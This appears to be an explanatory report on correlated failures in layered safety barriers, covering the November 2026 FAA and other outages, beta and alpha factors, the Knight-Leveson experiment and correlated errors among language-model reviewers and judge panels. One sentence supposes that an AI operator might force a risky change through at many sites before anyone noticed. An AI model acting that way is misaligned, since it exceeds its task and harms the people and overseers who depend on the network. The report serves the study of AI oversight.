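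The transmission company could run into this with its topology database. Suppose the database has a standby copy on a second server, and an urgent fix arrives for the software that both servers run. If the company installs the fix on both servers in one night and the fix is faulty, the company loses the database and the standby together. If it updates one server and waits a few days before updating the other (a staggered update), it keeps a working copy but leaves a known vulnerability unpatched on the other for longer.

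### Five outages in six days

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, five large American organisations had serious outages. The Los Angeles Times and The Post Millennial's *Trump fires cyber chief Sean Cairncross after outages hit airports, banks, NSA* both report the causes the organisations gave, the latter with more detail on Microsoft.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given by the organisation |
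|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and Copilot, into a second day | A hidden defect from an earlier capacity upgrade, which surfaced after a later network change and overwhelmed servers |
| 13 November | FAA | Radar and radio links at 17 of 22 regional centres | A newly installed router that flooded the network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking | An internal software bug |
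| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its classified internal network | "Temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance |

None of the organisations that had outages blamed an attack. The explanations come from the organisations themselves, and most are a sentence or two long. Marcus Rogers, a computer forensics specialist at Purdue, objected that some companies ruled out a cyberattack while saying they didn't yet know the cause. There is much more evidence about the FAA outage, because the agency's head had to explain it to Congress.

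### How one installation stopped US flights

L3Harris runs the 2002 network that carries radar and radio signals between FAA sites, and has been replacing its copper lines with optical fibre. At each site it installs a device from Juniper, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) brand, so that the old and new parts of the network can communicate. The routers L3Harris was removing were made in 2001, and the FAA was supposed to have replaced them by 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026).

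FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December what went wrong. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) and Travel Noire (2026) both cover his testimony, and together with the FAA's earlier statements it gives this sequence:

1. On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install one of the devices at a communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
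2. On 13 November a technician tried again. Nobody had noticed that the main fibre line at the site had a fault, which made the connection unstable and kept the device from configuring properly.
3. He forced the change through. This set off what Bedford called a "cascading event" on a backup copper line, and the device began to flood the network.
4. The flood reached about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. That is only 200 to 250 a second, but the older equipment on the network couldn't cope with it.
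5. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres began to lose radar and radio signals from time to time, on their backup lines as well as their primary ones.
6. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, because some frequencies and radar feeds still worked.
7. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a site in Amarillo, Texas, where a similar device installed three weeks earlier was also misbehaving. The network then recovered.

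Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, though not all because of the stop.

The case includes all three kinds of dependence. The flood spread from one site to others, which is a cascade. The primary and backup lines became unreliable together, presumably because both depended on the flooded network, so for the controllers this was a common-cause failure. The hidden fibre fault made a difficult installation much more harmful.

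The installation didn't look risky beforehand. The technician was experienced, and L3Harris had installed these devices at least 68 times without a problem, officials said in WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress*. But if every installation had the same independent chance of going wrong, 68 successes would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about 4 per cent. The record is even weaker evidence about an installation on a faulty line if none of the previous sites had one.

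Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool played no part, but an AI operator with privileged access could do similar damage. It would have missed the fibre fault, as the technician did. If its task was to finish the installation, it might have forced the change through, perhaps at many sites before anyone noticed the effect at the first.

#### The dispute over blame

L3Harris says the cause was an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre. It says it has asked the manufacturer to modify the software. HPE denies that its device was at fault. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, said the device isn't a router and that it worked as L3Harris had configured it, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*. He added that L3Harris didn't need the feature it had switched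 on for multicasting (sending one message to many recipients at once). On 1 December HPE said it had received no request for a software change.

Bedford told Congress that it was "a bad installation", but also that the outage had revealed a weakness in the network's design. The next day Duffy asked for an independent investigation of how L3Harris manages the network and an audit of how the FAA supervises the company. He complained that L3Harris had not handed over network logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since 14 November.

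These accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because two devices can each follow their settings correctly and still flood a network when connected. Each party also has a reason to stress its own version. L3Harris and HPE both have contracts and reputations to protect, while Duffy is asking Congress for about $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, including a move to a new network that L3Harris doesn't own. His case for the money is stronger if old equipment caused the outage than if poor supervision of a contractor did.

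As a precaution, the FAA switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper devices and suspended further installations. Until then, all of those sites had the same weakness, and any of them might have started a flood under the right conditions. If the network has worked normally since, that also supports HPE's claim that the function was unnecessary.

### Rival explanations for the whole week

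The US administration says the five outages were unrelated. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", as The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reported. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said investigators had found nothing to connect them, although he had "absolutely not" seen so many in such a short time, according to CBS News' *White House national cyber director leaving his post, official says*. The best support for this view is that the stated causes differ and the only outage publicly explained in detail began with a technician at a single site in Arkansas.

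A competing explanation is that a common rush to patch caused the outages. Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems, according to three unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Sun. Stanciuc (2026) relays the story in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* and notes that her outlet had not verified it. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly gave much the same explanation.

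This explanation fits some of the outages better than others. It fits the NSA's best, because Clayton himself linked that failure to patching PHP, free software that runs many websites. Two unnamed people told a reporter that he was broadly right, though it isn't known whether AI or a human found the flaw. Apple's "internal update" could have been a security fix, but Apple hasn't said so. For JPMorgan, the only evidence comes from the unnamed sources, who may know more than the bank has published. The explanation fits Microsoft's outage poorly, since the company blames a capacity upgrade. It hardly fits the FAA's at all, because L3Harris first tried to install the El Dorado device in October, as part of a long programme to replace old telephone lines.

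The timing is also ambiguous. Microsoft's large November patch release came out on 10 November, two days before the first outage, which suggests a possible link. But the October release was larger, and Mullin's remark implies that no comparable run of outages followed it. If the number of patches were enough to explain the failures, October should have been at least as bad.

Some people blame the outages on the combination of AI and old systems. The strong version of this claim is that AI tools made changes that then failed, but nobody has published evidence of this for any of the five outages. Warner argues a weaker version, that AI has forced organisations to change their systems faster than old technology can tolerate. This is plausible for the NSA, where Clayton spoke of an old vulnerability that a major patch had exposed. The FAA certainly had old equipment, but nothing suggests that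 AI hurried the work.

These explanations partly overlap. Clayton called the outages separate but also said that organisations are now patching and upgrading faster. If the same pressure makes every organisation change its systems more often, each will have more accidents, and more of them will happen to fall in the same week, even though no outage causes another.

### Could it have been coincidence?

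T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". Checking this requires the average number of comparable outages in an ordinary week. Call it m. If outages happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of six or more in a given week follows from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare, unrelated events:

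1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24 + m⁵/120).

With an average of one a week, this is 1 − 0.3679 × 2.7167, or about 0.0006. That looks like strong evidence against coincidence. But nobody chose this particular week in advance, and people would have been just as struck by a cluster in March. The chance that at least one of a year's 52 weeks has six or more is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^52, or about 3 per cent. At other averages the result is very different:

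| Average outages per week | Six or more in a given week | Six or more in some week of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.017 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.084 | 99% |

If the average is one a week, coincidence is unlikely but possible. If the average is two a week, a cluster like this is more likely than not in any given year and needs no special explanation.

Even these figures understate how likely such a cluster is to occur by chance, because they use fixed calendar weeks. The November outages ran from a Thursday to the following Tuesday, so a count from Monday to Sunday would have split them. Counting any seven consecutive days raises the yearly chance, by a standard approximation, from 3 to about 12 per cent if outages average one a week, and from 58 to about 92 per cent if they average two.

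The answer therefore depends on the average, which nobody seems to have published, and on what counts as an outage. EU financial firms reported about 65 major technology incidents a week in 2025. By that standard, five or six in a week would be remarkably few. Outages that make national news are much rarer, but news coverage is a poor measure because editors pay more attention to a fourth outage once the first three have made headlines.

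The count of six is also uncertain. The table lists five outages, and some experts seem to have reached six by adding Marriott's on 17 November. Including the trouble at United Airlines and Wells Fargo on 16 November would make eight. If outages average one a week, the chance that a year includes a calendar week with at least five is about 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for at least six. Counting eight makes the cluster look more unusual only if the average stays the same. But anyone who counts a problem with United's pilot apps must also count every problem of that size in ordinary weeks, which would raise the average. At an average of three a week, the yearly chance of a week with at least eight is about 46 per cent.

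A fairer test would be to define which outages count before looking at the records, for example those that affect at least a million people for at least two hours, and then count how many there were in each of the previous 52 weeks. The transmission company can and should do the same with its own fault log, because control-room staff will also notice clusters and look for something to blame.

A very low probability would show only that outages don't arrive independently at a steady rate, which wouldn't prove the kind of common cause Marlin suspects. The rate may have risen instead. If heavier patching raised the average from one outage a week to two, a week with six would be much less unusual, even if the organisations shared no vendor or faulty update. This would still be correlated risk, because heavier patching would be making many organisations fail more often.

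### Who could settle it

Better evidence would come from the organisations' change records. For each outage, an investigator would want to know what change came before it, whether that change was a security fix, who found the flaw, and whether staff had shortened the usual tests. Above all, the investigator would want to know whether the change would have happened that week without the pressure to patch. If so, as seems likely for the router in Arkansas, that pressure didn't cause the outage.

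Organisations have little reason to publish such records, and the US body best suited to asking for them, the Cyber Safety Review Board, appears to have no members. The Department of Homeland Security set up the board in February 2022, with members from federal agencies and private companies. CISA administered it, but the board reached its own conclusions and aimed to publish them where possible. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Four senators asked for the board's return that May, according to Falls Church News-Press' *WARNER, COLLEAGUES CALL ON DHS TO PRIORITIZE CYBERSECURITY* (2025). Nothing indicates that the administration has appointed new members.

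The board might not have taken the case anyway, since it mostly examined break-ins and the administration says these outages were accidents. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge that conclusion and report to Congress by 1 December. The investigation and audit that Duffy requested cover only L3Harris and the FAA, so they can't show whether the other four outages had anything in common.

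## Combining failure probabilities when failures are not independent

Suppose the transmission company's AI assistant proposes 20 unsafe switching orders a year. Each of the three barriers (the second AI model, the power-flow check and the human approver) misses 1 unsafe order in 100. These numbers are illustrative, and real barriers would rarely be equally good. If the barriers fail independently, the probability that all three miss the same order is

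0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

At 20 unsafe proposals a year, this means 0.00002 unsafe orders get through a year, or one in 50,000 years.

This calculation takes a shortcut. The rule that holds for any three barriers, independent or not, is

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed).

Multiplying 0.01 by itself assumes that the power-flow check and the approver are no more likely to miss an unsafe order when the earlier barriers have already missed it. But the approver only has to catch the few unsafe orders that both the AI model and the power-flow check have passed, and these may be much harder to spot than an ordinary unsafe order. When line C was out for repair but the topology database showed it in service, the check and the approver each had a probability close to 1 of missing an unsafe order that the earlier barriers had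 missed.

If the company knows nothing about how its barriers depend on each other, it can be sure of only one limit, which is that all three can't miss more often than the best of them does alone. That is 1 in 100, or one unsafe order every five years. The same three miss rates are therefore compatible with one unsafe order in five years and with one in 50,000. (The true figure could be lower still if each barrier tends to catch what the others miss.)

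### The beta factor

The simplest way to include a shared cause is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backups. If each of n barriers misses with probability p, the chance that they all miss is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The term βp is the probability that the shared cause makes every barrier fail at once, and the other term is the probability that all the barriers fail for separate reasons.

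With β = 0.1 and three barriers, this gives 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.001. The company should then expect 0.02 unsafe orders a year, or one every 50 years. This is a thousand times the rate under independence, even though each barrier is as reliable as before and only one miss in ten has a shared cause.

| β | All three barriers miss | One unsafe order in about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 0.000001 | 50,000 years |
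| 0.001 | 0.000011 | 4,500 years |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 500 years |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 50 years |
| 1 (they always miss together) | 0.01 | 5 years |

Once β reaches about 0.0001, or one miss in 10,000, the shared cause contributes as much to the combined failure probability as all the separate causes together. At higher values of β, it contributes more.

The formula also shows that an extra barrier adds little protection. With β = 0.1, two barriers both miss with probability 0.00108, and a third lowers this only to 0.00100. If the AI model and the power-flow check have both missed an order, the chance that the approver misses it too is about 93 per cent. The company would reduce its risk far more by halving β than by adding a fourth reviewer with the same dependencies.

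Values of β for physical equipment come mainly from nuclear power. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a database of common-cause events. Analysts compile it by screening reports of equipment failures and coding the relevant ones, then estimate how often similar components fail together and how uncertain each estimate is.

Where there isn't enough data, engineers often use a checklist. For common-cause hardware failures, an annex to IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, has a checklist of 37 questions about defences such as physical separation and the use of different technologies. Each answer earns points, and more points mean a lower β, usually between 0.5 and 10 per cent. The points are based on engineering judgement, so the resulting β is less exact than it looks.

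Neither source covers AI reviewers or tired engineers. The 0.1 used for the transmission company is at the top of the checklist's range. That seems reasonable for barriers that all rely on one database, but the number is only an illustration.

### What alpha factors add

In the beta-factor model, either one component fails alone or the whole group fails, as PTC's software guide *Common Cause Failure Models* explains. Real shared causes often defeat some barriers but not others. For example, a misleading passage in the manual that the assistant summarises could fool both the second AI model and the approver, who reads the summary, but it wouldn't affect the power-flow check, which doesn't use the manual.

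The alpha-factor model separates these cases. For a group of three components, α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the fractions of failure events in which exactly one, two or three components fail. Suppose the company finds 100 unsafe orders that got past at least one barrier. If 90 got past exactly one barrier, 7 got past two and 3 got past all three, the alpha factors are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

To turn these into a joint miss rate, the analyst counts the individual misses. Of the 90 + 14 + 9 = 113 misses, 9 (8 per cent) happened when all three barriers missed. Each barrier misses 1 order in 100, so all three miss together with a probability of about 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008. At that rate, one unsafe order gets past all three barriers about every 63 years.

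A beta-factor model that counts every shared miss as a failure of the whole group would give β = 23/113, or about 0.2, and one unsafe order in 25 years. This simpler model is too pessimistic here, and it can hide the fact that one barrier often still works when a shared cause makes the other two fail.

Alpha factors are ratios, so an analyst can take them from a large collection of past failures and apply them to the failure rate of a particular plant. This only makes sense if the groups of components are comparable. A separate NRC report describes a common-cause group as components that are usually similar in things like mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A language model, a physics calculation and a person would hardly form a group by that test. An analyst who looked only for similar parts could therefore overlook the database they share.

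The same report warns that uncertainty in these models can also lead to overestimates. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines one possible improvement, which is to record why components failed as well as how many did. If causes were recorded, fixing the topology database would lower the estimate for database errors but not the one for misleading manuals.

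### Hard inputs and separately built programs

Barriers that share no vendor, database or cloud region can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this mathematically for programs that separate teams write to the same specification.

They imagine the whole population of programs that programmers might write for a job. For each input x, the difficulty θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. If two teams work without any contact, their programs are two random draws from this population, and both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. By the definition of variance,

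P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The probability that two independently written programs both fail on a random input is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. Multiplying the programs' failure probabilities gives only the squared average. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so the programs usually fail together more often than independence predicts.

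One failure raises the probability of another on the same input because it is evidence that the input is difficult. If an experienced engineer misreads an order, the order was probably confusing, so a colleague is more likely to misread it too, even in another building.

In the transmission company's case, suppose 1 per cent of unsafe orders are so confusing that each barrier misses them half the time. These account for half of each barrier's misses. To keep the overall miss rate at 1 per cent, each barrier must miss about 0.5 per cent of the remaining orders. Two barriers then both miss with probability

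0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.00505² = 0.002525,

which is about 25 times the 0.0001 that independence predicts. Nearly all of it comes from the hard orders. All three barriers miss with probability of about 0.00125, or 1,250 times the independent figure, and one unsafe order gets through in about 40 years. This happens to be close to the result for β = 0.1, but here no component has broken and no supplier is at fault.

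Eckhardt and Lee show that whether programs fail independently depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, not on how rare failures are. In one of their hypothetical cases, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes 17.

Majority voting can make errors more likely. On inputs that 60 per cent of possible programs get wrong, adding more programs to the vote raises the chance of a wrong majority. In the transmission company's system, by contrast, any one barrier can block an order. Adding a barrier therefore can't let more unsafe orders through unless people rely on it and check less carefully themselves. It will probably block more safe orders, though.

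### Choosing barriers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team works in the same way, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If method A and method B have different difficulties on each input, the result becomes

P(both fail) = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two.

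The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for B, in which case A and B fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose again that each of two barriers misses half of the 1 per cent of unsafe orders that are hard for it, but that different orders are hard for each barrier. The probability that both miss an unsafe order is then about 0.000076, which is a quarter lower than if their misses were independent and about one thirty-third of the probability when the same orders are hard for both.

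This is the best argument for the company's power-flow check. An oddly worded work order may confuse both a language model and a person, but it doesn't affect a calculation of how much current each line will carry. The check still depends on the topology database, though.

There is little evidence that anyone can reliably achieve negative covariance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, mention one experiment that found it but call that case rather contrived. They think positive covariance is more likely in practice, though smaller than if both teams used the same method. They also point out that a very different method may be worse. If a new barrier has different blind spots but misses ten times as many orders, the pair can be less reliable than two copies of the better method.

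Developing diverse software can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus required diverse software for the A320's flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch these mistakes. A mistake in the requirements can cause every version to fail, even if the teams write them very differently.

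### The experiment with 27 programs

In multi-version (or N-version) programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Its advocates expected the versions to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

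Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

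Individually, the versions were very good. Six never failed, the average version failed about 700 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times, which is still less than 1 per cent. But many of the failures fell on the same inputs:

| Versions that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the million tests. If the versions had failed independently, at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, this would have happened on about 126. The discrepancy is even greater for three or more versions. They failed together on 704 tests, and independent failures would have produced fewer than one.

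Some of the shared mistakes were subtle errors in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the faults weren't a product of one university's teaching.

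Combining versions still helped. The average single version failed on 0.0007 of inputs, while the average majority vote of three failed on 0.00004, about 17 times fewer. Multiplying the failure rates as if failures were independent would have given about 0.000001, understating the vote's actual failure rate by a factor of more than 30. Littlewood and colleagues add that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

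#### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than the versions in those UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused versions to fail together. That makes sense if testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

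The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA experiment, with six versions in six programming languages, in which identical faults were rare. But that experiment counted faults in the code and didn't test whether failures were independent. Two programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input, and such joint failures are what defeat a vote.

Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the versions gave different wrong answers, although a voting system could detect that disagreement. The objection matters for a machine that can stop safely when its programs disagree, but not for the transmission company, whose three barriers can only pass or block an order. If all three wrongly pass an order, they give the same answer, so there is no disagreement to detect.

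A NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, is better evidence than the argument over methods. Its team included John Kelly, one of the critics, and its development process was close to the one UCLA recommended. Knight and Leveson report that 20 versions from four universities went through 921,000 tests and again did not fail independently.

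Critics can fairly object that the 1986 experiment was narrow, since the programs were short, students wrote them, and everyone solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other programs. The experiment is still strong evidence against assuming independence, but its tenfold excess of joint failures shouldn't be copied into other assessments.

The old objection to N-version programming was its cost. Large language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with the idea again. If the same model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did. An assessor has to measure how similar the errors of different AI models are.

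### When an average correlation hides joint extremes

Many analysts summarise dependence with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. In the example with the confusing orders, the correlation between two barriers' misses is only about 0.24, but the barriers miss together 25 times as often as they would if they were independent. When failures are rare, even a low correlation can mean a large increase in joint failures.

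Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often all three barriers miss together. With a beta factor of about 0.25, each pair has the same correlation as with the confusing orders, but all three barriers miss about twice as often (0.0025 instead of 0.00125). Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that a single coefficient could capture such patterns.

The same problem appears with quantities that vary continuously, such as losses on loans or loads on power lines. Analysts often use a copula, a formula that combines the quantities' separate probability distributions into a joint one. This lets them choose each distribution separately from the dependence between the quantities. With a Gaussian copula, they transform each quantity to follow a normal distribution and assume that the transformed quantities jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution, in which correlations describe all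 the dependence.

What matters for safety is tail dependence, which is the chance that one quantity is extreme given that another is, as "extreme" comes to mean something rarer and rarer. In symbols,

λ = limit, as q approaches 0, of P(Y is in its worst fraction q, given that X is in its worst fraction q).

For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero at any correlation below 1, while the Student t copula can have the same correlation and a λ well above zero. The difference between the two copulas is easy to miss in ordinary data but very large in the extremes. Both rows below have a correlation of 0.5, and the t copula has four degrees of freedom, a setting that controls how heavy its tails are.

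| Chance that Y is this extreme, given that X is | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 13% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Student t copula | 29% | 26% | 25% |

If an analyst uses the Gaussian copula where the t copula is correct, the estimate for one-in-a-million events is too low by a factor of more than 50, even though the correlation is exactly right.

Mortgage securities before 2008 are the best-known case. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold the income in slices. The junior slices absorbed the first losses, so a senior slice lost money only if a very large number of borrowers defaulted. Its value therefore depended almost entirely on how likely the loans were to fail together. Many deals also pooled slices of other pools. In 2000 the financial mathematician David Li proposed using the Gaussian copula to model joint defaults, and it became a standard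 tool for pricing such products.

Much of the data came from years when American house prices were rising. Defaults in those years usually followed a personal misfortune, such as illness or a lost job, and a struggling borrower could often sell the house and repay the loan. Defaults in Florida and Nevada therefore seemed largely unrelated. When prices fell across much of the country, borrowers in many places lost the option of selling at the same time, and many slices with the highest credit rating suffered losses that the models had treated as nearly impossible.

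The formula was only partly to blame. Analysts underestimated how likely individual borrowers were to default, lenders had lowered their standards, and rating agencies earned fees from the banks whose products they rated. A t copula fitted to data from the same calm years might have done only somewhat better, because those data contained almost no information about a nationwide fall in prices.

The transmission company would make the same mistake if it tested its barriers on ordinary days and applied the result to a storm. On an ordinary day, the approver has time, the database is probably up to date, and misses may look almost independent. In a storm, repairs change the network faster than staff can record them, and orders arrive faster than anyone can review them. The assessor should therefore estimate the probability of joint misses separately for storm days, even if there are only a few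 a year.

### When multiplying is good enough

Engineers have good reason to treat some failures as independent. Identical devices may wear out years apart, so redundancy has made hardware much more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues add that this reasoning requires constant stress on the devices. Two transformers that would fail at different times in mild weather may both fail in the same heatwave.

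Multiplying also does little harm when there are few barriers, each is weak, and they share few causes of failure. If two barriers each miss 1 order in 10 and β is 0.01, the probability that both miss is about 0.0108, compared with 0.01 under independence. That 8 per cent difference is trivial beside the other uncertainties. With three barriers that each miss 1 in 100, the same β makes the independent figure too low by a factor of about 100. The independence assumption is therefore least reliable when the company has many strong barriers, which is also when multiplying gives the lowest failure probabilities.

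A useful compromise is to multiply within similar conditions and then average. Suppose 10 per cent of unsafe orders come during storms, when each barrier misses 5.5 per cent, and that each misses 0.5 per cent the rest of the time. The overall miss rate is still 1 per cent. All three barriers miss with probability

0.1 × 0.055³ + 0.9 × 0.005³ = 0.000017,

which is one unsafe order in about 3,000 years instead of 50,000. This is probably still too optimistic, since some orders in a storm are harder than others and the barriers still share a database. Littlewood and colleagues suggest treating such a figure as the most that anyone should claim for a system, and not as an estimate of its reliability.

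Dependent barriers still reduce risk, and it would be a mistake to treat them as worthless. With β = 0.1, the company's three barriers let through one unsafe order every 50 years, while a single barrier would let through one every five years. If an unsafe order can black out a city, that tenfold reduction is well worth paying for.

The company can't establish independence by observing the barriers in operation. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption for systems that must almost never fail. To be 99 per cent confident that no more than one unsafe order in a million gets past all three barriers, the company would need to observe about 4.6 million unsafe orders without one getting through. At 20 a year, that would take 230,000 years. Showing with the same confidence that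 no more than 1 in 1,000 gets through would take about 4,600 unsafe orders. The company could run that many in a simulator, provided that the test orders include the confusing ones in realistic proportions.

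## Measuring how often AI models fail together

Engineers often choose beta factors for hardware from a checklist, but for AI models the assessor has to measure errors directly. The basic method is to give two models the same test cases with known answers and count how often they fail separately and together.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of cases, and both are wrong on 5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1 per cent.

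The conditional failure rate is the probability that one model fails, given that the other has failed:

P(B fails, given that A failed) = P(both fail) / P(A fails) = 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5.

When A errs, B errs half the time, although B errs on only a tenth of all cases.

The error correlation, written ρ, compares the joint failures with the number expected under independence:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)) = (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.44.

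Both the correlation and the conditional failure rate are worth calculating, because the correlation can look low when one model is much better than the other. If A errs on 1 per cent of cases and B on 20 per cent, and B is wrong every time A is, the correlation is only 0.2. But B's failure rate on the cases A gets wrong is 100 per cent, so B is useless as a check on A.

Correlated errors affect how the transmission company should test its second AI model, which reviews the assistant's switching orders. Suppose each model misjudges 1 per cent of orders, and their errors have a correlation of 0.44. The reviewer then misses about 45 per cent of the unsafe orders that the assistant proposes. If the company tested the reviewer only on unsafe orders invented by its engineers, it might find a miss rate of 1 per cent and wrongly rely on that figure. It should therefore test the reviewer on unsafe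 orders that the assistant has proposed.

### Correlated errors across hundreds of models

Worry about shared models began with hiring. In 2021 Kleinberg and Raghavan argued that when firms use the same algorithm, which they called algorithmic monoculture, they can make worse decisions as a group, even if that algorithm is the most accurate one available to each of them. Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2022 that systems built from the same components would tend to produce the same outcomes, so one person might be rejected by all of them.

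Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the available models are. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second, averaged across pairs of models. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 13 and 33 per cent.

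That baseline makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The measure also differs from the error correlation because it covers only cases where both models are wrong. Still, it shows that comparing two models' answers will often miss a joint mistake.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. Such a result is a good reason to ask both suppliers whether their products share a base model, though it doesn't prove that they do.

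The same study simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for any firm. The firms also made their best hires with the latest models, whose errors were more correlated but less frequent. Using a variety of models therefore isn't always worth a loss of accuracy.

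*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure called error consistency. It takes the share of cases where two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides the difference by its maximum possible value. In the example above, the models are both right or both wrong in 90 per cent of cases, against 82 per cent expected by chance, so their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. This equals the correlation because the two models have the same error rate. The paper's own measure, CAPA, also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gave to each option.

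Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

### Newer models and larger panels

Many companies now use several language models as a panel of judges and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average error correlation was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

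A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many judges the panel added at the same correlation, it could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8 per cent of the time.

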